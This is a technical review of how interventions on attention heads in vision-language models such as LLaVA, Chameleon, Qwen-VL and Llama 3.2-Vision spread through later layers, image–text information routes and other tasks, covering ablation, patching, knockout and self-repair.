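# Whether local interventions on attention heads have network-wide effects in multimodal models

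## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to intervene on one?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Its core is a language model, which typically contains several hundred attention heads, small units that copy information from one part of the input to another. To learn what a head does, researchers often remove or strengthen it and observe how the output changes. If the model stops repeating a false claim from the prompt, for example, they attribute the repetition to that head.

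That inference is not straightforward, because in some experiments attention also shifted in layers that the researchers had not changed, in some cases away from the text and towards the image. How much this matters for the claim that a few heads explain a behaviour depends on what a head computes and what changes when someone removes it.

### The arithmetic of one head

A language model first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this passage in terms of a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every component adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads, working in parallel, add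 information from other positions. A feedforward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result:

new vector = old vector + sum of the head outputs + MLP output

The model normalises the vector to a standard scale before each of these two steps. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

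Attention is the only part of the network that carries information between positions (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). The MLP works on one position at a time. So if an image enters the model as a sequence of tokens, any image information that affects the answer must pass through at least one attention head.

A head has four trained matrices, conventionally Q, K, V and O (for query, key, value and output). Write xᵢ for the vector at position i as the layer begins, and d for the width of the head. The head then computes three things:

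s(i, j) = (xᵢQ · xⱼK) / √d

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k)

h(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) xⱼVO

The first line gives a match score between position i, which receives information, and position j, which supplies it. The second line is the softmax, which exponentiates each score to make it positive and then divides by the total, so that the weights a(i, j) for a given i sum to one. The third line uses these weights to sum what the source positions supply, giving h(i), the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i. All sums run over positions up to and including i, because these models generate text from left to right and no position can use information from a later one. Q and K determine where the information comes from, while V and O determine what the head copies.

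Attention weights sum to one, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Suppose a text position attends to an image token with score 1, an earlier text token with score 2, and itself with score 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The image attention share, which is the fraction of attention that goes to image tokens, is 24%. If the earlier text token's score drops, the image token's weight rises even though its own score has not changed. A higher image attention share can therefore mean that the image tokens match better or that the text tokens match worse.

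### Where the image enters

LLaVA, an openly released model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*), set the pattern for the more common design. It uses a ready-made image encoder (CLIP) to convert a picture into a grid of feature vectors, then a single trained matrix to project those vectors into the space of the language model's word embeddings. The resulting image tokens sit in the same sequence as the text tokens, and the language model processes both with the same heads and MLPs. Recent Qwen-VL models work this way too. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) calls this design token insertion and describes it as the dominant one.

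Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision keeps the image out of the text sequence. NVIDIA's model card, *llama 3.2 11b vision instruct*, describes an adapter made of cross-attention layers, which feed the output of an image encoder into an existing text model. In a cross-attention layer, the receiving positions are text and the source positions are image vectors only. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has one such layer after every fourth self-attention layer. BLIP, an older model for captioning and question answering, also has cross-attention layers in its text component. *CoMemo* (2025) classifies Flamingo and Idefics as cross-attention models too.

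The way a model combines images and text affects what an intervention on a head can change. With token insertion, image and text tokens share one softmax, as in the example above, so attention can move from one to the other. In a plain cross-attention layer, the softmax covers only image tokens, so the image attention share is always 100%. Increased reliance on the image would have to appear in some other quantity, such as the size of what the layer adds to the text positions.

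The two designs also treat image vectors differently. Böhle and colleagues note that token insertion updates image vectors in every layer, just as it does text vectors, whereas standard cross-attention makes no lasting updates to them as the text moves through the network. Removing a head from LLaVA at all positions therefore also removes its contribution to the image tokens, and later text positions will draw on the altered image vectors. This cannot happen in plain cross-attention, though some variants do update the image vectors and so lie between the two designs.

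In LLaVA-type models, image tokens cannot draw on the question when the image comes first, because the question comes later in the sequence. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA with both orders, choosing one at random for the first turn of each conversation.

Far more is known about self-attention heads than about cross-attention heads. In their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) call cross-attention largely unexplored. They say it is hard to study partly because removing a head in the text layers changes the queries that the next cross-attention layer uses, which makes it difficult to tell whether a measured effect comes from the removed head or from the cross-attention layer.

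### What each intervention changes

In every intervention, the researcher runs the model, overwrites one internal quantity, lets the model recompute everything after that point, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. Interventions differ in which quantity they overwrite, what they replace it with, and at which token positions.

| Intervention | What it changes | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
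| Zero ablation | h(i) becomes a vector of zeros | Usually every position |
| Mean ablation | h(i) becomes an average of the head's outputs | Usually every position |
| Resample ablation | h(i) becomes the head's output on another input | Positions that correspond in the two inputs |
| Activation patching | Any chosen internal value becomes its value from another run | Chosen positions, often only one |
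| Attention knockout | s(i, j) becomes minus infinity, so a(i, j) becomes zero | Chosen pairs of receiving and source positions |
| Output scaling | h(i) becomes αh(i), for a chosen number α | Every position, or only those where the model writes its answer |
| Attention bias | s(i, j) becomes s(i, j) + b, for a chosen number b | Chosen pairs, for example text positions drawing on image tokens |

The three ablations leave the head's attention weights unchanged and replace only what it adds to the residual stream. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later layers may never receive a zero from that head in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues warn that such values can push the model away from its natural range of activity, in which case a drop in performance is weak evidence about the head's normal role. The head's average output is closer to what later layers normally receive, and its output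 on a different real input is closer still.

Studies differ in how they compute the mean. Ferrando and colleagues define it over many examples in which the researcher has altered the information relevant to the task. Kadem and Zheng describe an average over a dataset. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that repeat false object counts from the prompt, averages the head's output over the tokens of the same input and uses that average at every position. This removes the differences between tokens but keeps whatever the head contributes to all of them in common. For example, a head that marked the whole scene as a beach would keep part of its effect.

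Resample ablation is activation patching applied to a head's output, with the replacement taken from a run on an input that lacks or reverses the relevant information. Patching can also target other components. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying one MLP output vector from a run on a different prompt flips the model's prediction from Italy to France. One can patch a value from a corrupted input into a normal run to see what breaks, or a value from the normal run into a corrupted one to see what recovers. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) patched vectors from one image's run into another's and measured how closely the resulting output distribution matched the first image's.

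Attention knockout stops one token position from attending to others without removing the attention head. In the original version, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, such as those naming the subject of a factual question. They did this in all heads across a window of consecutive layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), so the method did not at first test individual heads. Serra and colleagues applied it to vision-language models to block attention between text and image tokens, again in all heads of selected layers.

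A mask of minus infinity is applied before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow until they sum to 1. Blocking the text token in the invented example raises the image token's weight from 0.24 to 0.73. An attention bias is a milder use of the same term in the equation. Zero leaves the score unchanged, minus infinity removes the source, and other finite values raise or lower the score. Adding 1 to the image token's score would raise its weight to 0.47. In both cases the intervention itself increases the head's share of attention on the image, so only a shift in other heads or layers would count as spread.

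Scaling a head's output by a factor α is the same as zero ablation when α = 0 and changes nothing when α = 1. Values above one amplify the head's contribution, and negative values reverse it. Kadem and Zheng give −1 and 5 as examples from work on steering. Scaling does not change the head's own attention weights.

Papers do not use these names consistently. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* calls its mean ablation an attention head knockout, although it blocks no particular route between positions. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), "ablation" means multiplying a head's weight matrices by a small factor, which reportedly makes its attention undifferentiated. If the factor shrinks Q or K, all the match scores approach zero and the softmax gives every available position nearly the same weight. The head still adds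 to the residual stream, but its output is close to a plain average over the preceding tokens. Shrinking V or O would instead shrink the output, which is close to zero ablation. Two papers that both report "ablating" ten heads may therefore have affected later layers in quite different ways.

The choice of positions to intervene on can matter as much as the choice of replacement value. In one experiment, Geva and colleagues zeroed the output of whole attention blocks for ten consecutive layers, but only at the last token of the subject's name. This measures what attention contributes to the vector at that position. Zeroing the same blocks at every position would also have changed all the other vectors that later positions draw on.

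### Three meanings of "network-wide"

A claim that an intervention has network-wide effects may refer to effects on later layers, on how information moves between image and text, or on other tasks. The following sections discuss these separately.

An intervention changes later layers if unmodified heads in those layers distribute their attention differently, or if the residual stream holds different vectors there. Nearly every intervention causes some change of this kind, because later layers compute from the stream it altered. The size and pattern of the change are informative when compared with the effects of removing heads at random.

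A change in image–text traffic means that text positions take more or less of their information from image tokens. The image attention share is a convenient but imperfect indicator of this change because, as Ferrando and colleagues caution, attention weights don't reflect the magnitude of the vectors they multiply. A large weight on a very small vector moves little information.

A change on other tasks means that the model gets better or worse at something the researchers were not trying to affect. They can establish this from the model's behaviour alone.

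None of the three guarantees the others. Removing a head in the final layer can't disturb later attention, because there is none, but the head may serve several tasks and its removal could harm all of them. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the heads that contributed most to vision, and attention that had clustered on the main subject of a picture spread across the image. A judge model rated 83% of captions accurate before the removal, 81% with five heads removed, 78% with ten and 66% with twenty. The spread of attention doesn't prove that image–text traffic fell, because attention can flatten across the image while the total going to the image stays the same. The drop in accuracy doesn't show damage to other tasks either, since one would expect these heads to support describing pictures.

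*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports a different pattern. Removing three heads from one model and ten from each of two others raised the share of attention on the image in all three, while accuracy on three general benchmarks changed by at most four percentage points. The paper identified the heads with a counting task, but removing them also stopped many false answers about colour. This counts as spreading to another task if the intervention targeted false counts, but not if it targeted copying from the prompt, which includes the false colour answers.

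## How does image information normally reach the text tokens?

To judge whether removing a head has changed how information flows between image and text, one needs to know how it flows in an unaltered model. When image and text tokens share one sequence, there are two obvious routes. The final position, where the model predicts the next word, can attend to the image tokens directly, or it can read image information from the question tokens after they have attended to the image. Researchers have tested both routes, mostly with attention knockout, and found that the route used varies with the model, the task and the word being predicted.

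### Through the question tokens in LLaVA

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues gave four LLaVA models six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The types ranged from choosing between two materials for a door to working out what a bicycle and a dog have in common. They put the image before the question and analysed only questions that the model answered correctly. They then blocked one connection at a time across a sliding window of nine layers and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

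In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13b, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image had the largest effect. The answer's probability fell by about 60% on average when the blocked layers were centred on layers 0 to 4. It fell again around layer 10, by about 21% on average for four question types and by less for the two that required comparison or logic. Stopping the final position from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Stopping the final position from attending to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight one on open questions about an object's attributes.

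To find out what information moves at each stage, Zhang and colleagues blocked the image patches containing the objects in the question separately from the other patches. Blocking the other patches produced most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches produced most of the later drop. They concluded that the question tokens receive general information about the scene first and details of the relevant objects second, and that the combined result then moves to the final position. A separate measurement supports this order. When they converted the final position's vector into word probabilities after each layer, the probability of the correct answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the network.

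The size of a drop is an imperfect measure of how much the model uses a connection. Blocking a connection in a nine-layer window leaves it open in the model's other 31 layers, and information may pass through those instead. So the negligible effect of blocking the final position from the image doesn't prove that information never moves directly between them in LLaVA.

### Through a single token in Chameleon and Emu3

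Serra and colleagues found a much narrower route in Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch to generate both images and text. The route runs through a special token that marks the end of the image. Because this token comes after the image, it can attend to every image token, and later text can attend to it.

The researchers blocked text positions from attending either to this one token or to the image tokens before it. The scores below are for question answering on VQAv2 and captioning on MS-COCO, where a higher score means a closer match to human captions.

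| Model | Task | Untouched | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Chameleon's performance fell more when it lost one token than when it lost all the others. Emu3's results were less clear, because its captions depended mostly on the end-of-image token, but its answers to questions suffered more when it couldn't access the image tokens. LLaVA-OneVision showed the opposite pattern to Chameleon. It scored zero on questions, although a model that had only lost access to the image should still guess some answers correctly, so the block may also have disrupted its ability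 to answer at all.

Patching supported the same contrast. Serra and colleagues took the end-of-image vector from a picture of one animal and inserted it into the model's run on a picture of another. The first animal's name then became more likely than the second's in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

Attention weights alone would have misidentified which token carries image information to the text in Chameleon. In the model's middle and late layers, the last image token received between 66% and 86% of the text's attention to the image. Yet its vectors contained almost no information about what the picture showed. Pictures of the same animal didn't have similar vectors at that position, though they often did at the end-of-image token. A change in the share of attention going to the image can therefore reflect attention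 to a token that carries very little information about it.

Generating images does not by itself produce this bottleneck. Janus and VILA-U also generate images, but they build on pretrained language models, and their image information reaches the text through many tokens, as in LLaVA. Serra and colleagues suggest that training from scratch, the objective of producing both images and text, and an image encoder that captures low-level features all contribute to the bottleneck. Their comparison of finished models can't separate these causes.

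They showed that further training can make a model less dependent on the end-of-image token for image information. When they fine-tuned a model with that token hidden from the text, its performance without the token gradually approached its normal level. Ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the dependence.

### Through cross-attention layers

*FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) compared a cross-attention model, Llama 3.2-Vision, with two token-insertion models, LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It used the same nine-layer windows as Zhang and colleagues but extended the method to captions and step-by-step reasoning.

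Long answers create a problem of measurement. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small losses compound. If a block lowers every token's probability by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.8%. To correct for this, Saporita and colleagues took the L-th root of each probability, where L is the number of tokens in the answer:

change (%) = 100 × (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L)

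Here p is the answer's probability in the untouched model, and p̂ is its probability with the connection blocked. In the example, the measured change becomes −5%, regardless of the answer's length.

Image information again reached LLaVA's text tokens in two stages, starting in the earliest layers. It arrived in a single stage in the other two models, beginning at the first cross-attention layers in Llama 3.2-Vision and occurring in the middle layers in Qwen2.5-VL. Two models that insert image tokens can differ in timing as much as either differs from a cross-attention model. An intervention at layer 5 might remove image information that has already reached the text in one model, but come before most of the transfer in another.

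These experiments block whole groups of connections, whereas *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) examined individual heads. The researchers studied BLIP, which has cross-attention layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each question, they paired two images that differed in one respect, such as whether a puppy or a goat was lying on grass. They patched one head's output at a time from the run with the correct image into the run with the wrong image, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the correct answer. They also corrupted the text by replacing the answer options.

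Three cross-attention heads in BLIP had unusually large effects across all three datasets. One, in layer 3, directed attention from a word to the matching part of the image. Another, in layer 5, usually directed attention away from the object. The third, in layer 0, reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise received much of it, and spread attention more evenly over the rest. In LLaVA, seven heads had large effects under both image and text corruption, and all seven functioned only like BLIP's layer 0 head. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads link words to objects and LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

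The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. The researchers inspected those seven LLaVA heads at the marker that opens the model's reply, near the end of the input. But Zhang and colleagues had found that image information enters LLaVA mainly at the question tokens, much of it in earlier layers. Heads that link words to objects could be active there without showing up in this comparison. The attention maps used to classify the seven heads also did not cover another dozen LLaVA heads, all in layers 14 to 20, that had consistently large effects only when the image changed.

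### How the route changes with the task

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used different tasks, and partly because knockout shows what a model can do without a connection rather than how it normally uses that connection. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of images that called for different answers to the same question. While the model processed the first image, they replaced the question tokens' vectors at every layer with those from its run on the second. If the answer switched to match the second image, the model was relying on information in the question tokens; otherwise, information in the image tokens had determined the answer.

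| Task | Answers that followed the question tokens: drawn shapes | Answers that followed the question tokens: photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Locating one object relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Locating one object in the image | 0% | 90% |

The model named objects by reading the image tokens directly, but worked out spatial relations through the question tokens. For the position of a single object, the route depended on the kind of picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because a photograph contains distractors, so the model may first have to find the object. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming partly onto the question tokens, but rewording the question did not change the dominant route.

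In the same model, using knockout to block attention from the final position to the image tokens in every layer left object-naming accuracy unchanged for shapes and raised it by 1.4 points for photographs, even though patching had identified this as the route in use. To test whether the question tokens could have supplied the information instead, the researchers replaced the image with random noise but kept the question tokens' vectors from the original run. The correct object still ranked first among the permitted answers for every shape and for 82% of photographs. The question tokens had therefore already held the information in the original run, and the model could use it when the image tokens carried no competing answer.

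This is good evidence that a spare route exists, but it doesn't show that the route is unused in normal operation. Patching makes the two routes carry conflicting answers and shows which one has more influence on the output. Normally both carry the same answer, and the weaker one may still contribute.

The spare route also differs between models. Blocking the question tokens' access to the image did not lower Qwen3-VL-4B's or InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy at naming shapes, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image. That agrees with the dependence on question tokens that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA models. It is harder to reconcile with Salazar and colleagues' own patching results, which they say show the same pattern in LLaVA as in Qwen, except in locating a single object. Perhaps LLaVA's question tokens need some access to the image before the final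 position can use it properly, even if they don't carry the object's identity, but neither method settles this.

Saporita and colleagues found that the task also matters in longer answers. All three of their models drew directly on the image while writing captions and throughout their step-by-step reasoning on chart questions. But when the researchers supplied the finished reasoning as part of the input, it already contained what the models needed, so blocking the text from the image had much less effect on the final answer, and very little in Llama 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL.

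### How the route changes from word to word

Models also rely on the image more for some words in a sentence than for others. In LLaVA's captions, Saporita and colleagues found that blocking text positions from the image lowered the probability by 70% for "another" but only 2.5% for "of". Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, gave models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle and asked for both answers in a fixed format. Attention to the image peaked as the model produced the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle as it produced the number. Reversing the order of the tasks also reversed the order of the peaks.

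They then blocked attention to the image at particular moments. The lighter block cut off only the position producing the next word from the image. The total block also cut off the text positions between the image and that word, so they could not pass image information along. When applied at the fruit's name, the lighter block reduced LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 65% to 33%, and the total block reduced it to 15%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 65% to 47% under the lighter block and 29% under the total block. The further loss under the total block suggests that intermediate tokens had been relaying some of the image information in these larger models. When the researchers applied the total block while the model was writing "The fruit in the image is", accuracy did not fall in any of the four models they tested.

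The models' answers without the image differed a great deal. LLaVA-OneVision-7B called 104 of the 179 strawberries bananas, apparently falling back on a common fruit. The 0.5-billion-parameter version took nouns from the maths puzzle in 79 cases, saying, for example, that the fruit was money. Qwen2.5-VL-7B denied that there was a fruit, or said the question did not apply, in 109 cases. The Qwen models sometimes recovered once the block had passed, first denying that there was a fruit and then naming it correctly. Cutting off the image can therefore look like a failure of vision in one model and a change in willingness to answer in another.

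These losses seem to conflict with Salazar and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-VL-4B could name objects without direct access from the final position. The models and prompts differ, and an unrelated puzzle gives the model other nouns to use. The scoring may also matter. Salazar and colleagues picked the highest-scoring word from a list of valid answers, so a model that would have written "not applicable" would still receive credit if it ranked the correct object above the others. Gupta and colleagues judged what the model actually wrote. No experiment has yet applied both scoring methods to the same blocked model.

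### Why the width of a route matters

These results suggest that cutting a single narrow route should have wide effects, while cutting one of several parallel routes may have almost no effect, although none of the papers tests this as a general claim. If all the image information that reaches the text passes through one token, blocking that token should harm captioning, classification and question answering alike. If several routes carry the same information, the others can still supply it when one is cut. If the routes divide the information between them, cutting one should cause a partial loss, perhaps only on certain tasks.

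Chameleon fits the first case. Blocking its end-of-image token hurt every task Serra and colleagues tried, while blocking the equivalent token in LLaVA-OneVision barely mattered. The fine-tuning experiment also fits, because the damage shrank once training had opened other routes. Qwen3-VL's object naming shows duplicated information. Its handling of spatial relations is closer to a main route with a partial substitute. Blocking the question tokens from the image reduced accuracy on photographs from 85% to 50%, still well above the 26% the model scored with no image. Emu3 falls in between, with a gate that matters more for captions than for questions.

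The number of tokens that carry image information need not match the number of heads that move it. In Chameleon, image information passes mostly through one position, but Serra and colleagues blocked that position in every head at once. Many heads may read from it, and removing any one of them could have little effect. Image information spread over hundreds of tokens might still depend on a few heads to collect it. The knockout experiments don't show how many heads are involved, and Salazar and colleagues say that the heads behind each route have yet to be identified.

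This makes a small change in behaviour after head ablation ambiguous. The head may have contributed nothing, or it may have carried image information that the model could also get elsewhere. In the second case, later layers can draw on a different source while accuracy stays the same, so a researcher who measures only accuracy would miss the change.

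## How can a change to one head alter layers that were not touched?

Removing a head takes one term out of the sum that makes up the residual stream, so later layers receive a different input even though their weights are the same.

### From the missing term to a later head

Suppose the prompt is "Describe the four waterlilies", and an early head copies the number from "four" to the position of "waterlilies". If a researcher zeroes that head's output, the vector at "waterlilies" no longer holds the number. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), information stays in the residual stream until some layer deletes it, so the missing number can affect both the next layer and a layer twenty layers later.

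Before a later layer uses the vector, the model normalises it. Many models do this with a formula called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = Gx / σ(x), where σ(x) = √(average of the squared entries of x)

G scales each entry by a trained amount. Because σ depends on the whole vector, removing one head's contribution rescales everything that remains, including information from other components. The vector is divided by σ, so a smaller σ enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small text model. On the tokens where the head most raised the score of the correct next word, removing it lowered σ in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

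They measured the normalisation just before the output, but the same arithmetic applies at the entrance to every layer after an ablated head. A match score is the product of two normalised vectors, so if both grow by 2%, the score grows by about 4%. The softmax then gives slightly more weight to the tokens that already scored highest.

The later head builds its queries, keys and values from the rescaled vectors, and Elhage and colleagues separate the three because a change in each has a different effect. A change in the query at a receiving position alters how that position distributes its attention across the sources. A change in the key at a source position alters how much attention that source receives. A change in the value leaves the attention weights as they were but alters the content the head copies. In the waterlily example, a later head that supplies numbers to the final position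 may give "waterlilies" a lower score because the key there has changed. If the head still attends to that word, it copies no number from it.

A researcher who records only attention weights will therefore miss part of the change's effect on later layers. A later head could keep 60% of its attention on the image and still pass on something different, because the image vectors themselves had changed. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to separate changes in attention from changes in the vectors, which is to run the model once to collect the attention weights and then again with those weights frozen. Freezing the original attention weights during an ablation would show how much of the effect remains when attention cannot change.

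### How the image share can rise when the image scores do not

The softmax turns a small change in text scores into a visible change in image attention. Take a later head that attends to 500 image tokens, each with a score of 0, and 20 text tokens, each with a score of 3. Its image attention share is

500e⁰ / (500e⁰ + 20e³) = 500 / (500 + 402) = 55%

Now suppose that an ablation upstream lowers the text scores from 3 to 2.8 and leaves the image scores alone. The share becomes

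500e⁰ / (500e⁰ + 20e²·⁸) = 500 / (500 + 329) = 60%

The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. *Look on Demand* (2026) measured attention at the first generated token in LLaVA-1.6-7B and found that each text token received much more attention than each image token. Image tokens still received most of the attention in the early layers because there were so many of them. In deeper layers, the text total gradually overtook the image total.

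With equal scores inside each group, the ratio of image attention to text attention depends on only two things:

image attention / text attention = (number of image tokens / number of text tokens) × e^(image score − text score)

Raising the image scores by 0.2 would give the same 60% as lowering the text scores by 0.2.

In the example, the weight on every image token grows by the same 9%, so the head copies the same blend of image patches as before, only more strongly. The contribution from the text shrinks by 11%. That could be enough to change the model's answer, and even to correct it when the text was misleading, but the head is no better at selecting the relevant patches.

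There is also some evidence that models don't reliably attend more to the image when they need it more. *When Language Overrules* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images. The model tended to under-attend to the image more on questions where removing the image hurt accuracy most. The paper also found that deleting up to 90% of image tokens could leave accuracy intact. In the invented example, keeping only 50 of the 500 image tokens would cut the image's share of attention from 55% to 11% without changing any attention score.

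Image attention rose after prompt-copying heads were removed. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* acknowledges that it did not trace how secondary changes in other heads arose, so the rise could have begun with changes in the text scores, the image scores or both.

### Direct and indirect effects

Write y(h, m) for the model's score for one answer word when the head outputs h and all later components output m. An ablation replaces h with h′, and the later components then produce m′ instead of m. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give definitions that amount to the following:

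total effect = y(h′, m′) − y(h, m)

direct effect = y(h′, m) − y(h, m)

indirect effect = y(h, m′) − y(h, m)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Researchers find the direct effect by ablating the head while holding every later component at its original output. They find the indirect effect by restoring the head and setting the later components to the outputs they had under the ablation.

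Apart from the final normalisation, the score is a sum of contributions from all the components. If the researcher also holds the scale σ at its original value, then

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

This holds only approximately when the scale changes. For example, a 2% fall in the scale would raise a score of 12 to about 12.24 even if no component's output changed.

The direct and indirect effects of ablating a head can have opposite signs. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The direct effect is −0.5 and the indirect effect is about +0.3. Researchers call this offset self-repair.

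McGrath and colleagues note that a component can have a direct effect only through what it adds at the final position, where the model predicts the next word. A head that carries image information into LLaVA's question tokens has no direct effect there. It influences the answer only by changing what later heads compute, so changes in untouched layers are part of how such a head normally works rather than a side effect of the experiment.

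McGrath and colleagues found a related pattern when they ablated whole layers at different depths of a 7-billion-parameter text model, using 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In the last layers, almost all of the effect was direct, since few later layers remained for the ablation to affect.

### What layer order and masking rule out

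Within one forward pass, ablating a head can affect only what is computed after it. Earlier layers have already finished, and the other heads in the same layer run in parallel from the same input, so they don't change. The MLP in that layer usually does, because in most models it runs after the attention heads. Ablating a head in the first layer can therefore affect nearly the whole network, and seven of the ten prompt-copying heads that researchers removed from LLaVA-OneVision are in that layer.

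The causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones, adds a second limit. If the image comes before the question, an intervention at the question tokens cannot alter the image tokens in any layer. The image tokens' keys and values also stay the same, so their match scores can change only through the queries at text positions.

By contrast, ablating a head at every position alters the image tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaVA-type models, image tokens evolve layer by layer towards vectors that can be interpreted as words. The ablation could disturb this process.

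"Text positions" also needs a precise meaning, because it can include the system prompt as well as the question. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical order as system prompt, image, then question, so an intervention at all text positions can affect the image through the system prompt. Putting the question before the image would let the question affect the image too, although *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) points out that the question tokens could then no longer attend to the image.

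The main exception to the causal mask is a model with full attention over the prompt. In *PaliGemma* (2024), image and prompt tokens attend to one another so that the image tokens can draw on the question from the start, and only the output is causally masked. Versions with a causal mask over the prompt, or over both prompt and image, performed clearly worse, which suggests that the trained model uses the path from question to image. In such a model, changing a head only at the question tokens can alter the image tokens from the next layer onwards.

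| Where the researcher changes the head | Causal mask, image first | Causal mask, question first | Full attention over image and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens only | Image tokens cannot change | Image tokens can change | Image tokens can change |
| Every position | Image tokens can change | Image tokens can change | Image tokens can change |
| Answer tokens only | Image tokens cannot change | Image tokens cannot change | Image tokens cannot change |

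A model's name alone is not enough to tell which column applies. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a study of vision-language models as robot controllers, used PaliGemma but placed the instruction in the causal part of the sequence, which again prevents information from passing from text tokens to image tokens. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), a robot model built on Qwen3-VL, lets image and language tokens attend to each other in both directions.

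### When the generated words change

Within a single forward pass, ablating a head cannot affect earlier layers. But a model writes an answer by running one pass for every new token, each conditioned on the tokens it has already produced. Suppose the ablation changes a word in the answer from "four" to "three". The vector for "three" then enters the first layer on the next pass, so from that point on, even layers before the ablated head can compute different attention weights.

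Attention can therefore differ between two complete answers both because one run lacks the head and because the words are different. A sentence about three flowers might draw more attention to the image than a sentence about four, regardless of why the model wrote it. To isolate the effect of the head, researchers can compare the runs before their words diverge or feed the same words to both.

### Extra dependencies in cross-attention models

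In a plain cross-attention model, removing a head from the text layers doesn't change the image vectors, but Kadem and Zheng point out that it changes the queries that the next cross-attention layer uses. The softmax then redistributes attention among the image patches, so the layer adds a different mix of image information to the residual stream. Later self-attention heads carry that mix to other text positions, where it changes the queries for the following cross-attention layer.

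In Llama 3.2-Vision, the effects of an early ablation can pass through this cycle several times. The image attention share would not change as a result, because it is fixed at 100% in those layers.

The changed queries may matter less than this suggests. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that the attention weights within each cross-attention layer of the 11-billion-parameter model fell consistently on the same image features, regardless of the text query. If attention barely changes with ordinary differences in text, it may also barely change when a head is removed. But the analysis summed the weights of many heads, which could hide a few that do depend on the query. Ablating a head may also change a query in ways that ordinary text does not.

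### How far a change is likely to reach

A head can have a path to another head and still have little influence on it. Each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can use separate parts and never interact.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) estimates how common such separation is by using the weights alone to compare what each head adds to the residual stream with what each later head picks up. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs aligned significantly more than chance on the key side, and 34% significantly less. On the value side, 25% were above chance and 65% below. The strongest links often spanned many layers. Heads in layer 0 aligned weakly with those in layers 1 to 7 but strongly with those in layers 10 and 11, so removing an early head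 might have its most direct effect near the end of the network.

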